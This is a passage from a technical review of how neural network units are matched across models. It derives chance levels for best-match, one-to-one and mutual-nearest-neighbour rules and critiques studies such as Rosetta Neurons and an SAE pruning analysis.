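Wang and his co-authors wrote that either the networks had learned different representations or subspace matching was a poor way to measure similarity. In *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (2019), Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues favoured the second possibility. They proposed centered kernel alignment (CKA), which compares layers by whether they treat the same pairs of images as similar. They tested it on ten convolutional networks of ten layers each, trained from different starting weights. Given a layer of one network, CKA identified the corresponding layer of another 99.3% of the time, compared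 with 45.4% for linear regression.

Kornblith and colleagues also found that the networks were similar mainly along the few directions in which their activations varied most. That may explain the low subspace scores, because a unit can share its main variation with the other network and still have enough variation of its own to exceed the tolerance. But rotating a layer does not change its CKA score, even if the rotation thoroughly mixes the units, so two layers can have a CKA of 1 without any pair of closely matching units.

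## Two unrelated networks: the chance level of each rule

The simplest model of two unrelated layers is a similarity matrix of pure noise. Let layers A and B have $n$ units each, and let every entry of the matrix be an independent draw from the same continuous distribution, so that ties do not occur. Every matching rule still finds pairs in this matrix, and we can calculate how many it finds and how similar the paired units appear.

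### The best of many noise scores

The correlation between two unrelated response profiles is rarely exactly zero. Over $T$ independent inputs, it varies around zero with a standard deviation $s$ of about $1/\sqrt{T}$. Best match picks the highest of $n$ such scores. A normally distributed score exceeds $ts$ with a probability of roughly $e^{-t^2/2}$, so the highest of $n$ lies near the value of $t$ at which $n\,e^{-t^2/2}=1$. This gives

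$$\text{best noise score}\approx s\sqrt{2\ln n}.$$

With 1,000 units and 1,000 inputs, $s$ is 0.032 and the formula gives 0.118. The exact expected value is $3.24s$, or 0.103, so the formula is somewhat too high at this size. The noise score rises very slowly with the number of units, and for a million units the formula gives only 0.17.

The same formula applies to cosines between random directions, with the number of dimensions in place of $T$. In 768 dimensions, the best of 16,384 random features would have a cosine of about 0.16 with a given feature, far below the usual threshold of 0.7 in SAE studies.

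Exclusive pairing removes little of this inflation, even though units can no longer share the same best match. Mordant and Segers (2020), in *Maxima and near-maxima of a Gaussian random assignment field*, prove that with normally distributed scores the mean of the best assignment also grows like $s\sqrt{2\ln n}$. Half of their proof is a simple construction that goes down the rows in order and gives each row the highest-scoring column still free. The first row has $n$ columns available, the second has $n-1$, and the last has only one. Halfway down, a row still has $n/2$ columns available, and $\sqrt{2\ln(n/2)}$ is barely smaller than $\sqrt{2\ln n}$.

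For 1,000 units, this crude procedure averages about $2.92s$, which is 90% of the best-match mean. The Hungarian algorithm's mean is at least this high and at most the best-match mean, so in the example with 1,000 inputs, it lies between 0.092 and 0.103 for pure noise.

### The random assignment problem

Mathematicians know the exact gap between best match and one-to-one assignment for another kind of noise. Suppose each entry in the table measures mismatch, so lower is better, and is drawn independently from an exponential distribution with mean 1. The smallest of the $n$ entries in a row averages $1/n$, so best match, which takes the minimum of each of the $n$ rows, has an average total of 1. Finding the one-to-one pairing with the smallest total in such a table is called the random assignment problem.

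Mézard and Parisi argued in 1987, using a non-rigorous method from statistical physics, that the expected cost of the cheapest assignment tends to $\pi^2/6\approx1.645$ as $n$ grows. Aldous (2000), in *The zeta(2) limit in the random assignment problem*, proved it. Parisi also conjectured an exact formula for every $n$,

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{cheapest total}]=\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{1}{i^2},$$

which Linusson and Wästlund later established in *A Proof of Parisi's Conjecture on the Random Assignment Problem*. For ten units the sum is already 1.55.

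For 1,000 units, the total mismatch averages 1,000 under random pairing, 1.64 under one-to-one assignment and 1 under best match. The assignment total is 64% higher than the best-match total, but both rules get nearly all of the benefit of choosing matches instead of pairing units at random.

The penalty for exclusivity shrinks if B has spare units. With twice as many columns as rows, the row minima add up to 0.5. The total for the one-to-one assignment tends to $\pi^2/12-(\ln 2)^2/2\approx0.582$, which follows from a general formula in *A Proof of Parisi's Conjecture* and is only 16% higher.

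Aldous also showed that in a large table, the cheapest assignment gives a unit its $k$-th best partner with probability $2^{-k}$, so half the units get their best match, a quarter their second choice and an eighth their third. If a study finds that the two rules agree on half of the units, that is therefore about the level of agreement expected from noise. These exact fractions may not hold for correlations, whose noise is closer to normal.

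### Collisions and mutual pairs

Some chance levels don't depend on the distribution of the scores at all. Under best match, each unit of A is equally likely to pick any unit of B, so the probability that nobody picks a given unit of B is

$$\Big(1-\frac1n\Big)^n\to e^{-1}\approx 37\%.$$

The number of A's units that have a given unit of B as their best match approaches a Poisson distribution with mean 1. Karelas, Lugosi and Zhang (2026) note this for several kinds of random table in *Cycle structure of best-response dynamics in random bimatrix games*. About 37% of B's units are the best match of exactly one unit of A, 18% of two, and 8% of three or more. About 63% of A's units share their best match with at least one other unit. Frequent shared matches are therefore no evidence that one network has surplus units for the same feature, as in the face-filter hypothesis from the AlexNet study.

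Mutual nearest neighbours look like a stricter test, but they are common in noise too. A pair is mutual if its score is the highest of the $2n-1$ entries in its row and column together. Each of those entries is equally likely to be the highest, so the probability is $1/(2n-1)$. The table has $n^2$ entries, so the expected number of mutual pairs is

$$\frac{n^2}{2n-1},\qquad\text{or a share of}\qquad \frac{n}{2n-1}\approx\frac12 .$$

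Karelas and colleagues study this count in game theory. In a game where the two players' payoffs are always equal, a mutual pair is a pure Nash equilibrium, a combination of moves that neither player can improve by changing only their own move. The count varies little from table to table, with a standard deviation of about $\sqrt{n/8}$, so two unrelated layers of 1,000 units should give about 500 mutual pairs, plus or minus 11.

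Layers of different sizes change the share. With $n$ units in A and $N$ in B, a row and a column together contain $n+N-1$ entries, and the share of A's units in a mutual pair becomes

$$\frac{N}{n+N-1}.$$

If network B has four times as many units as network A, chance alone pairs 80% of A's units but only 20% of B's. A study that reports only one of these percentages can therefore make chance matches look like strong or weak agreement.

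Mimun, Quattropani and Scarsini (2022), in *Best-Response dynamics in two-person random games with correlated payoffs*, derive this count as part of a more general result. In their model, the two players' payoffs for a combination are equal with probability $p$ and independent otherwise, and the expected number of equilibria is

$$p\,\frac{nN}{n+N-1}+(1-p).$$

Ordinary matching corresponds to $p=1$, because both directions use the same table. With $p=0$, the two directions use unrelated tables and the expected number of mutual pairs is 1, however large the layers are. A researcher can therefore easily guard against chance pairs by computing the A-to-B matches on half of the inputs and the B-to-A matches on the other half. This makes the noise in the two tables independent, so about one chance pair should remain, while pairs with a strong real correlation should survive.

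Without such a split or a threshold, the mutual rate also responds weakly to real matches. Suppose a share $q$ of A's units have an exact twin in B, and every other score is noise. The twins pair up with each other. That leaves $(1-q)^2n^2$ entries between units without twins, and each of these is still a mutual pair with probability $1/(2n-1)$. The total share is about

$$q+\frac{(1-q)^2}{2}=\frac{1+q^2}{2}.$$

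If a fifth of the units have perfect twins, the mutual rate rises only from 50% to 52%. A mutual rate of 60% would mean that 45% of the units have twins.

### Match rates at a threshold

A threshold removes most chance pairs. How many it removes depends only on $c$, the average number of B's units that pass the threshold with a given unit of A by chance. This average is $n$ times the probability that one noise score passes. The rates below hold for large $n$.

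For best match, a unit counts if at least one partner passes. The number of passing partners is approximately Poisson with mean $c$, so the match rate is

$$1-e^{-c}.$$

For greedy one-to-one matching, imagine lowering the threshold gradually, so that the average number of passing partners grows from 0 to $c$. Call the current value $x$, and let $m(x)$ be the share of units already paired. A small step $dx$ adds about $n\,dx$ new entries to the table of passing scores. A new entry becomes a pair only if its row and column are both still free, which has probability $(1-m)^2$. So

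$$\frac{dm}{dx}=(1-m)^2,\quad m(0)=0,\qquad\text{which gives}\qquad m(c)=\frac{c}{1+c}.$$

Going through noise scores from highest to lowest amounts to picking the edges of a random graph in random order. *The Average Performance of the Greedy Matching Algorithm* (Dyer, Frieze and Pittel, 1993) analyses two greedy procedures on sparse random graphs, one of which picks edges at random.

A pair at level $x$ is mutual if no better entry exists in its row or its column. Each of those conditions has probability $e^{-x}$, so the match rate for mutual nearest neighbours is

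$$\int_0^c e^{-2x}\,dx=\frac{1-e^{-2c}}{2}.$$

No exclusive rule can match more units than the largest set of passing pairs in which every unit appears at most once. Karp and Sipser's algorithm finds such a set, up to a negligible fraction, in a sparse random graph. It first pairs units that have only one possible partner, repeats this as long as such units exist, and then picks edges at random. Mastin and Jaillet (2013), in *Greedy Online Bipartite Matching on Random Graphs*, quote a bound for two-sided graphs that is exact up to $c=e$. In that range it simplifies to

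$$2-\frac{2y+y^2}{c},\qquad\text{where } y=c\,e^{-y}.$$

At $c=1$, $y$ is 0.567 and the ceiling is 54%.

The Hungarian algorithm optimises the total score, so its match rate also depends on how the scores are distributed. For exponential costs, integrating Aldous's density for the costs in the best assignment gives a match rate of $1-c/(e^c-1)$, which is 42% at $c=1$ and only 5% at $c=0.1$. Because these costs cannot fall below zero, an excellent pair lowers the total hardly more than a good one, and the algorithm passes over many excellent pairs to lower it further.

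Excellent pairs count for more when scores are normally distributed. Adapting Aldous's argument to these scores gives $P(E_1E_2>x)$ as the probability that a pair at level $x$ belongs to the assignment, where $E_1$ and $E_2$ are independent exponential variables with mean 1. This adaptation lacks a proof that the limit exists. Integrating the probability from 0 to $c$ gives the Hungarian column below.

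| Chance partners per unit, $c$ | Best match | Greedy one-to-one | Mutual nearest neighbours | Hungarian, normal noise | Ceiling for exclusive rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 86% | 67% | 49% | 69% | 78% |
| 1 | 63% | 50% | 43% | 49% | 54% |
| 0.5 | 39% | 33% | 32% | 32% | 35% |
| 0.1 | 9.5% | 9.1% | 9.1% | 8.6% | 9.1% |

The rules' chance levels differ noticeably only at lenient thresholds. At strict thresholds, acceptable partners are rare, so two units seldom match the same one, and forbidding them to share it changes little. For small $c$, the chance level of best match exceeds those of greedy matching and mutual nearest neighbours by only about $c^2/2$.

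A small increase in the threshold turns a lenient rule into a strict one. With 1,000 units and 1,000 independent inputs, $c$ falls from 1 to 0.1 as the correlation threshold rises from 0.098 to 0.118. At a threshold of 0.5, about 50 independent inputs would be enough to bring $c$ below 0.1. At the thresholds that Borobia and colleagues use for decoder vectors, random directions in hundreds of dimensions would almost never match under any rule. If the rules differ widely at such thresholds, the cause must be structure in the layers that independent noise lacks, such as near-duplicates.

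### How real layers differ from independent noise

Independent scores are a poor model of two real layers, even if the layers have learned nothing in common. For example, if a shared response to brightness raised every score by the same amount, the match rate at a fixed threshold would rise under every rule. The mutual pairs would stay the same, because the rankings in each row and column would not change.

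The inputs are often not independent, because neighbouring positions in an image, or neighbouring moments in a film, have similar content. A thousand such inputs carry less information than a thousand independent ones, so the standard deviation of chance correlations over $T$ inputs is larger than $1/\sqrt{T}$.

*The Platonic brain bridge hypothesis* (2026) selects between 184 and 190 sparse features that align with brain activity from each of three multimodal models. It pairs these features across models with the Hungarian algorithm, using 13,383 time points from the television series *Friends*. The mean absolute correlation between paired features is 0.51 to 0.53. To estimate the chance level, the study shifts one model's series in time by every possible amount, joining the end back to the beginning, and repeats the matching after each shift. The highest mean absolute correlation among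 12,044 shifts is 0.038 or 0.039, depending on the models.

If the time points were independent, the formula for maxima would give at most about 0.03. This counts each feature twice because a strong negative correlation also qualifies. The null values exceed this, probably because neighbouring moments are similar, but the observed correlations are still more than 13 times the highest null value. A second control, which matches random sets of other features, gives about 0.04. It is less informative because, if the full sets of features are large, two small random samples will rarely contain each other's counterparts, even when every feature has one.

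Units within a layer also resemble one another. Suppose each layer of 1,000 units consists of 100 groups of ten near-copies. The table then breaks into blocks of almost equal scores. About half of the groups in A have a mutual partner group in B, and within such a pair of groups only about half of the units form mutual pairs, because tiny differences in score determine which units match. The chance rate for mutual nearest neighbours therefore falls from 50% to about 26%. The noise score for best match falls as well, because there are fewer distinct candidates for each unit.

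Hubs, points that are near neighbours of unusually many others, have a more drastic effect. They are common in high-dimensional spaces, where the distances from any point to all the others become nearly equal. *Prediction hubs are context-informed frequent tokens in LLMs* (2025) illustrates this with 10,000 distances between random points. In 300 dimensions, most are close to 25 and none is below 20. Every point still has a nearest neighbour, but a little noise can change which point that is. A few points become the nearest neighbours of many others without necessarily being similar to them in any meaningful way. The paper calls these nuisance hubs.

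*GICDM* (2026) measured hubness among images in the embedding spaces of common vision models by counting how often each image appears among the five nearest neighbours of other images. Even in the least affected case, 10% of the images appeared in no other image's list, and the top 1% appeared more than four times as often as average. If the lists were random, the number of appearances would be roughly Poisson with mean 5, and only 0.7% of the images would appear in none.

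The same thing can happen in matching, where the neighbours are units rather than inputs. A unit of B that follows the overall strength of the input may correlate a little with every unit in A and become the best match of many units that have no real counterpart. Best match accepts all of these pairs, while the exclusive rules allow the hub only one partner. In the extreme case, where a single unit of B is the best match for all of A, the number of mutual pairs drops from about $n/2$ to one. Hubs can therefore create a large gap between the rules without any difference in what the networks have learned.

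The independent model can greatly overestimate how many mutual pairs arise by chance. *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* (2026) uses mutual nearest neighbours to find neurons that recur across models, which it calls Rosetta Neurons. As a null, it shuffles the input positions for one model and reruns the matching, three times at each model size. Only about 20 to 100 matches remain. If the scores were independent, about half of the units would match, which is far more than 100 in a network with thousands of neurons.

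Shuffling preserves each neuron's distribution of activations, so neurons that fire rarely but very strongly can still be hubs. A single chance overlap between two peaks produces a high correlation. Hubs would reduce the number of mutual pairs, as would groups of similar neurons or any additional filter on the matches. So even for mutual nearest neighbours, where the formula is exact under independence, measuring the chance level is safer than assuming it is one half.

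### Repeating the pairing on null data

For any rule that selects good scores, a proper null has to include that selection. Researchers should first destroy the correspondence between the networks, then recompute the similarity matrix and run the same pairing rule on it. At least one study of features in language models instead uses the average score of randomly chosen pairs, which leaves out the selection. In the noise example with 1,000 units and 1,000 inputs, random pairs average zero, while best match averages 0.103 and the assignment at least 0.092. Compared with random pairs, both would appear to show that the networks share features.

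Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) make this point more generally in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*. The hypothesis holds that neural networks become more alike as they grow, even if some process images and others process text. Studies of it often compare every layer of one model with every layer of another and report the highest similarity. Deeper models have more layer pairs, so the highest score rises even if the models are unrelated. With $M$ comparisons, the inflation is at most of order $\sqrt{\ln M}$, the same slow growth as in best match.

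The remedy is to shuffle the order of the inputs for one model, using the same shuffle for all its layers, and then repeat the whole analysis, including the search for the maximum. In a test on random data, the uncorrected maximum was higher for models with 128 layers than for models with two. Correcting each layer pair separately before taking the maximum left some of this inflation, whereas correcting the final maximum removed it.

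The correction also changed results on real models. Across 204 pairs of vision and language models, it lowered the correlation between linear CKA, a layer similarity measure, and the language models' capability from 0.86 to 0.45. The correlation stayed near 0.85 for a measure that compares only which inputs are close neighbours in each model. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) uses the same procedure, with one shuffle for all layers and the aggregation step repeated.

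The same procedure works for units. Shuffle the inputs of network B once, in the same way for all its units, so that the correlations among B's own units survive. Recompute the table, apply the pairing rule, and record the mean score or match rate $R^{(k)}$. After $K$ shuffles, compare the results with the observed value $R$:

$$p=\frac{1+\#\{k:R^{(k)}\ge R\}}{K+1}.$$

With 200 shuffles, the smallest possible p-value is 1/201. Shuffling each unit separately would be a mistake because it would destroy the groups of similar units that affect the chance level.

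To express how far a result exceeds chance, Gröger and colleagues take a high percentile $\tau$ of the null scores and rescale, so that $\tau$ becomes 0 and the best possible score stays at 1:

$$R_{\text{cal}}=\max\!\Big(\frac{R-\tau}{R_{\max}-\tau},\,0\Big).$$

This rescaling gives a sensible zero point, but the resulting score is not the share of units with real counterparts. For two layers of 1,000 units with independent noise, the 95th percentile of the mutual rate is about 52%, so an observed rate of 60% is rescaled to 0.17. Under the twin model above, the same 60% means that 45% of the units have exact counterparts.

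The $p$-value from shuffling is valid only if, when the networks are unrelated, every reordering of the inputs is equally plausible. Gröger and colleagues warn that grouped inputs need shuffles that keep the groups intact. For a convolutional layer, this means shuffling whole images and leaving the positions within each image in order.

*Modeling and Interpreting Correlations, Null Distributions and Significance Levels in Neural Tracking* (2026) compares ways to estimate chance correlations between a stimulus and brain recordings that follow it over time. Random shuffling destroyed the stimulus's time structure as well as its link to the recording, so the null correlations clustered too tightly around zero and ordinary chance correlations looked significant. Pairing the recording with a real but unrelated stretch of the stimulus gave a more realistic spread. Shifting the stimulus circularly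 also preserved its time structure, but produced a second group of high null correlations because the signal resembles itself a short time later.

Even a careful shuffle removes everything the two networks share, including correlations that arise only because both receive the same images. A match rate above this null therefore shows that the units respond to something in common, but not that training caused the shared response. Testing the effect of training requires running the matching on untrained networks with the same unshuffled inputs, as the Rosetta Neuron study also did. Kapoor and colleagues applied a random rotation to one network, which tests whether the individual units matter or only the space they span.

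SAE decoder vectors are compared without inputs to shuffle, so their chance level can be estimated from random vectors instead. Random vectors of length one give the chance level for directions spread evenly through the space, but real decoder vectors may concentrate in a smaller part of it, which makes high cosines more likely. A stricter null would use random vectors drawn with the same mean and covariance as the real ones, then scaled to length one.

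## Mutual nearest neighbours in vision and language models

When two layers are the same size, best match and one-to-one assignment give every unit a partner, even a unit with no real counterpart. Mutual nearest neighbours leaves many units unpaired and returns a list of pairs that researchers can inspect or use. The number of pairs is a poor score for the whole layer, since a unit can be unpaired either because nothing in the other network resembles it or because a near-copy in its own layer scored slightly higher with the same partner.

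The rule has a longer history in computer vision. In *Neural Best-Buddies*, Aberman, Liao and colleagues (2018) look for corresponding points in pictures of different kinds of object, such as a lion and a cat. The lion's mane has no counterpart in the picture of the cat, and requiring matches to be mutual helps to exclude it. They also discard pairs in which either point activates the network only weakly.

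Leroy, Cabon and Revaud (2024), in *Grounding Image Matching in 3D with MASt3R*, match pixels between two photographs of the same scene, which helps to work out where the cameras were. To save time, they start from a sparse grid of pixels in one image, move from each pixel to its nearest neighbour in the other image and back, and repeat until the pairs are mutual. This finds only some of the mutual pairs, but it gave more accurate camera positions than using all of them.

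The geometry of a scene provides an independent check on pairs matched between photographs. Neural networks have no such check, so studies that match their units need other evidence that the pairs are real.

### Rosetta Neurons

In *Rosetta Neurons*, Dravid, Gandelsman and colleagues (2023) looked for common units in eight vision models that differ in design and training. Five take images as input. Three of these are ResNet50 networks, one trained on class labels, one on captioned images (CLIP) and one on unlabelled images (DINO). The other two, DINO-ViT and MAE, are vision transformers trained without labels. The remaining three models, BigGAN, StyleGAN2 and StyleGAN-XL, generate images from random numbers.

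Making two generators produce the same image is hard, so the study matches each generator only with models that take images as input. The generator produces 1,600 images and the other model processes them. The method then computes the Pearson correlation, over all images and positions, between every channel of one model and every channel of the other, regardless of layer.

The matching rule is looser than the one in the earlier example. A pair counts if each unit is among the other's five most similar units ($K=5$), so one unit can belong to as many as five pairs. (The printed formula would select the five units with the lowest correlation, presumably a slip that arose because the paper calls the correlation a distance.)

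Dravid and colleagues find units common to several models by keeping the generator units that have a partner in every other model. Those partners don't have to match one another. Several generator units may respond to the same thing, so the method merges units that are among each other's five nearest neighbours within the generator. Around 50 concepts typically remain. The paper doesn't report how many units were kept before merging, or what share of all units they made up.

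Heatmaps of the matched units highlight the same parts of the same images. In images of the class "tench" (a fish), the shared concepts include the fish, a person's head, hand and shirt, and contours, shading and skin tone.

Stronger evidence comes from using the matched units to guide image generation. Dravid and colleagues fed a photograph to one of the image-input models and recorded the activation maps of its matched units. They then searched for an input to the generator that made the partner units produce similar maps. When the generator had been trained only on cats, a photograph of a dog yielded an image of a cat in the same pose, which would be hard to explain if the paired units responded to unrelated things.

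They also added the matched units to a standard method for reconstructing photographs with StyleGAN-XL. On 5,000 ImageNet photographs, the peak signal-to-noise ratio, a measure of pixel accuracy, rose from 13.99 to 15.42 decibels. The baseline used no pairs, so the increase is evidence that the pairs help, but it doesn't show whether mutual matching chose better pairs than another rule would have.

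In a third test, they lowered a single generator unit's map and searched for an input that fitted the altered map. This emptied a glass of beer and cleared the food from a plate. These edits show what the generator unit controls but don't involve its partners in the other models.

Two units can be correctly matched and still be mislabelled. A unit in StyleGAN-XL and one in the DINO ResNet50 seemed to respond to a dog's tongue, but in an image where the tongue was not visible, both were also active where it would normally be. Dravid and colleagues present this as a risk of spurious correlations. Both units may be responding to the surroundings of a tongue.

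The study has no chance baseline. Its argument that mutual choice removes noisy matches rests on a result from image matching that points in two sets are most likely to be mutual nearest neighbours if both sets come from the same distribution. But two sets can come from the same distribution without any point having a true counterpart. If two unrelated layers have equal size and independent scores, half of their units are in mutual pairs even at $K=1$.

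At $K=5$, the chance level is far higher. Take a unit of A and its best match in B, and sort the scores in the unit's row and its partner's column into one list, highest first. The partner has at least five better candidates only if the first five scores in this list all come from the column. In large layers of equal size, each of them does so with probability one half. The partner therefore has the unit among its top $K$ with probability

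$$1-2^{-K},\qquad\text{which is } \tfrac{31}{32}\approx 97\%\ \text{ for } K=5.$$

The average number of pairs per unit follows from the integral used for mutual pairs before, except that up to four better scores may now exist in the row and in the column:

$$\int_0^\infty\Big(e^{-x}\sum_{i=0}^{4}\frac{x^i}{i!}\Big)^2dx\approx 3.8 .$$

Requiring a partner in all five other models does little to exclude chance matches. At least $(31/32)^5$, or 85%, of the generator's units would pass by chance, compared with 3% at $K=1$.

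Scores in real networks are not independent, so the true chance level is probably much lower, but the existence of a mutual pair is still weak evidence at $K=5$. Requiring a minimum correlation would make the evidence much stronger. Even if each image counts as only one independent observation, chance correlations over 1,600 images have a standard deviation of 0.025. A threshold of 0.2 would then exclude practically all chance pairs, except perhaps among units that respond strongly to only a few images.

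### Common units as models grow

The 2023 study shows that some units recur but doesn't measure how common they are. *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale*, by the same first author, counts them in models of increasing size. Two units match only if each is the other's nearest neighbour ($K=1$), again with no minimum correlation. The units come from transformers' MLP layers, which process each word or image patch separately.

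For language, the researchers paired models of similar size from four families (Pythia, GPT-2, OPT and Qwen2.5). The models had about 100 million to 30 billion parameters. The researchers ran each pair on about 10 million tokens (word pieces) of varied text. Because the families split text into tokens differently, the researchers divided the text only where both models had a token boundary, then averaged each unit's activations within each segment. For vision, they used 50,000 generated images to match diffusion models, which generate images, with three families of models that take images as input.

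In both domains, the number of mutual pairs $|R|$ closely follows a power law in the number of units $x$:

$$|R|=c\,x^{\alpha},\qquad \alpha\approx 0.5\text{ to }0.7 .$$

An exponent below 1 means that larger models have more common units, but these make up a smaller share of the total. The language models range from about 40,000 to 2 million units. Over this fifty-fold increase, the exponents imply that the number of common units grows 7 to 15 times, while their share of the total falls to between 14% and 31% of its initial value. Counting only units that recur in three families gave a similar trend.

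The researchers did little to correct for differing layer widths. They chose models of roughly equal size and used their average unit count as $x$. This is probably good enough. The number of mutual pairs cannot exceed the number of units in the smaller model, and if one model had twice as many units as the other, the average would be 50% above that limit. If the mismatch grew from zero to this level over the whole range of $x$, it would lower the exponent by only about 0.1, which can't turn proportional growth (an exponent of 1) into an exponent of 0.7.

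The researchers also repeated the analysis with $K$ above 1 for one pair of families in each domain. This gave more pairs of units at every size, but the exponents stayed within a narrow range below 1. The choice of $K$ strongly affects how many units count as common, but has little effect on how that number grows.

Chance pairs are unlikely to explain the trend. If the scores were independent, chance pairs would include half of the units at every size, and the exponent would be 1. In the shuffled data described earlier, the 20 to 100 remaining matches are at most 0.25% of the units, even in the smallest models. However, the shuffle moved individual tokens and patches, which breaks up documents and images, so shuffling whole documents would have been a fairer test. Untrained networks, which received the inputs in their proper order, also had few matches, and the number did not increase with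 size.

The share of mutual pairs could fall even if every unit still has a close counterpart. If larger models contain more near-copies of each unit, a unit's best match will more often score slightly higher with one of that unit's near-copies, so the pair will not be mutual. The best-match rate at a fixed correlation would help distinguish this effect from a real decline in shared units.

The researchers' own explanation is that features compete for a limited number of units. They assume that the $r$-th most important feature has importance $r^{-\beta}$, with $\beta>1$. Each feature has an isolation $s_r$, which compares how much of the variance in its most dedicated unit comes from that feature and how much comes from everything else. A network of $N$ units then solves

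$$\max_{s_r\ge 0}\ \sum_r r^{-\beta}\log(1+s_r)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_r s_r\le \kappa N,$$

where $\kappa$ is a constant. The logarithm means that isolating a feature further brings smaller and smaller gains, so the network spreads its capacity over many features. The solution is

$$s_r=\Big(\frac{r_0}{r}\Big)^{\beta}-1\ \text{ for } r<r_0,\qquad r_0\propto N^{1/\beta},$$

and zero for less important features. The number of features above any fixed level of isolation also grows as $N^{1/\beta}$. The observed exponents correspond to values of $\beta$ between about 1.4 and 2, which the researchers did not measure independently.

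The experiment differs from this theory because it counts mutual pairs at any correlation, while the theory requires a correlation above 0.5. In the theory, two units with isolation $s$ for the same feature have a correlation of $s/(1+s)$, and a feature counts as shared only if $s$ is above a threshold greater than 1.

Simulated networks reproduced the predicted exponents under the actual matching rule, but this may be a weak test. The simulation assigns units only to features with positive isolation, and the number of such features already grows as $N^{1/\beta}$. If no other units enter the matching, any rule that pairs a constant share of the units will give the predicted exponent.

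The theory also predicts that common units become more selective as models grow, while the rest become less so. To test this in vision models, the researchers showed GPT-5.4 the 20 images that most activated each unit and asked whether a single visual feature explained them. As the models grew, the share of units with such a feature rose among common units and fell among the others.

A case study compared two units of Pythia-6.9B, one common and one not, that both appeared to respond to JavaScript code. The researchers used each unit to pick JavaScript functions from a collection in six programming languages. The common unit achieved an F1 score, which combines precision and recall, of 0.98. The other achieved 0.09, barely better than the 0.06 from random selection. Matching alone did not find the common unit. The researchers had a language model label common units from the texts that most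 activated them, then chose the most strongly activated of those labelled as responding to JavaScript. The comparison covers only one unit of each kind.

The list of pairs also depends somewhat on the inputs. When the researchers matched two vision models on generated images instead of real ones, they found 93% as many pairs. The two lists had an overlap of roughly 0.8, so about one in seven of the pairs found with real images was missing. DINOv3, a newer vision model whose training constrains its intermediate activations, was an exception to the scaling trend and showed no steady increase.

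### Sparse autoencoders before and after pruning

Borobia and colleagues used mutual matching to study pruning, which compresses a model by setting some of its weights to zero. Magnitude pruning removes the smallest weights. Wanda, another method, also uses the size of the activations that each weight multiplies. The researchers trained SAEs on three small language models and on pruned versions of them, then compared the decoder vectors by cosine similarity.

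The article also defines best-match and greedy one-to-one rates but reports only the mutual rates, so readers can't tell how much the choice of rule matters. The mutual rate is a lower limit for the other two. In the lightly pruned model with the highest mutual rate, 83.9%, switching rules could raise the figure by at most 16.1 percentage points. Where the mutual rate is only a few per cent, the other two could be almost anywhere between that and 100%.

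SAEs trained on the same model from different random seeds have mutual nearest neighbour rates of 1.1% to 3.9% at a threshold of 0.7. Between SAEs for a dense (unpruned) model and a lightly pruned one, the rates are mostly 50% to 80%. The table below shows some of these results, along with perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text.

| Model | Pruning | Perplexity, dense to pruned | Mutual rate, dense to pruned |
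|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | Magnitude, 20% of weights | 64 to 94 | 73.2% |
| Gemma 3 1B | Wanda, 20% | 64 to 286 | 83.9% |
| Gemma 3 1B | Wanda, 50% | 64 to 34,020 | 30.6% |
| Gemma 3 1B | Magnitude, 60% | 64 to over 1 million | 1.2% |
| Gemma 2 2B | Wanda, 30% | 410 to 489 | 79.4% |
| Gemma 2 2B | Magnitude, 30% | 410 to 2,359 | 21.3% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | Wanda, 50% | 17.7 to 53.1 | 71.1% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | Magnitude, 50% | 17.7 to 2,583 | 51.1% |

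Even the low rates between seeds are higher than chance would produce. The SAEs for Gemma 3 have 9,216 features in a space of 1,152 dimensions, where the closest of 9,216 random directions would have a cosine of only about 0.11 with a given feature. The 2.7% rate between seeds on the dense model, or about 250 features, is a small but real overlap. Without the threshold, a mutual rate of 50% would be no better than chance.

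Borobia and colleagues treat the rate between seeds as a floor. The rates for lightly pruned models are 18 to 29 times higher, so they conclude that their measurements reflect pruning and not the variability of SAE training. But the two comparisons may also differ in whether the SAEs started from the same random weights. The researchers use seed 0 as the reference when comparing conditions, but do not state whether the pruned model's SAE shared its starting weights.

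The match rates are strong evidence that the SAEs for the dense and pruned models started from the same initialization. Magnitude pruning at 50% severely degrades Llama's predictions, yet the SAE for the pruned model matches 51.1% of the dense model's features. Two SAEs trained on the intact Llama model from different seeds match only 2.3%. Changing both the seed and the model should not give a much better match than changing the seed alone. A shared initialization would explain the difference, because two SAEs that begin with the same decoder vectors and receive similar activations are likely to end up with similar features in the same positions.

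A shared starting point does not guarantee a match, since only 1.2% of Gemma 3's features match after 60% magnitude pruning, fewer than between seeds on the dense model. The high rates therefore probably reflect both the shared starting point and similar activations. The rates can still be used to compare pruning methods if every SAE had the same starting point, but they do not measure the share of features that would reappear in an independently trained SAE.

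The SAEs' starting point could also affect the study's main finding, that rare features survive pruning better than frequent ones. After 30% magnitude pruning, 76.0% of the rarest fifth of Gemma 3's features had a match, compared with 14.6% of the most frequent fifth. Borobia and colleagues suggest that pruning destroys generic features and spares specialised ones. But a feature that rarely activates also receives fewer updates during training, so its decoder vector may stay closer to its initial direction. If both SAEs started from the same weights, rare features would then match well even if neither SAE had learned much about them.

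The researchers also tested whether well-matched features matter more to the model's output. The effects of removing a well-matched feature and a poorly matched one differed by at most 1.2%. The test may not be sensitive enough to detect a difference, because it replaces the model's activations with the SAE's reconstruction, which misses more than a third of the variance in the dense models. This reconstruction error probably changes the output far more than removing any single feature does.

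Matching the dense model's seed-0 SAE with a pruned model's SAE from another seed would help separate the effect of pruning from the effect of starting from the same seed. Borobia and colleagues trained three to five SAEs for each condition, so they could make this comparison without further training.

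## Networks of unequal size and soft matching

When one layer is wider than the other, the extra width alone can produce a high score. This is partly due to chance, because a wider layer gives each unit more candidates. A wide layer can also contain real counterparts for everything in a narrow one plus many other units, and both best match and one-to-one assignment can leave those other units out of the score.

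### A layer that matches everything

Khosla and Williams show the problem with three small layers. X and Y have three units each, and every unit of X has a cosine similarity of 0 with every unit of Y. Z has six units, which are copies of the units in X and Y. (The example scales each response profile to length one without subtracting its mean.)

Best match from X to Z scores 1 because every unit of X has a copy in Z. Best match from Y to Z also scores 1, but X and Y score 0 against each other. Two layers can therefore both match Z perfectly and have nothing in common. The score from Z to X is 0.5, because only three of Z's six units have a copy in X.

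One-to-one assignment has the same problem when the similarity matrix is rectangular. It pairs each unit of X with its copy, leaves the other three units of Z out of the average, and gives a score of 1.

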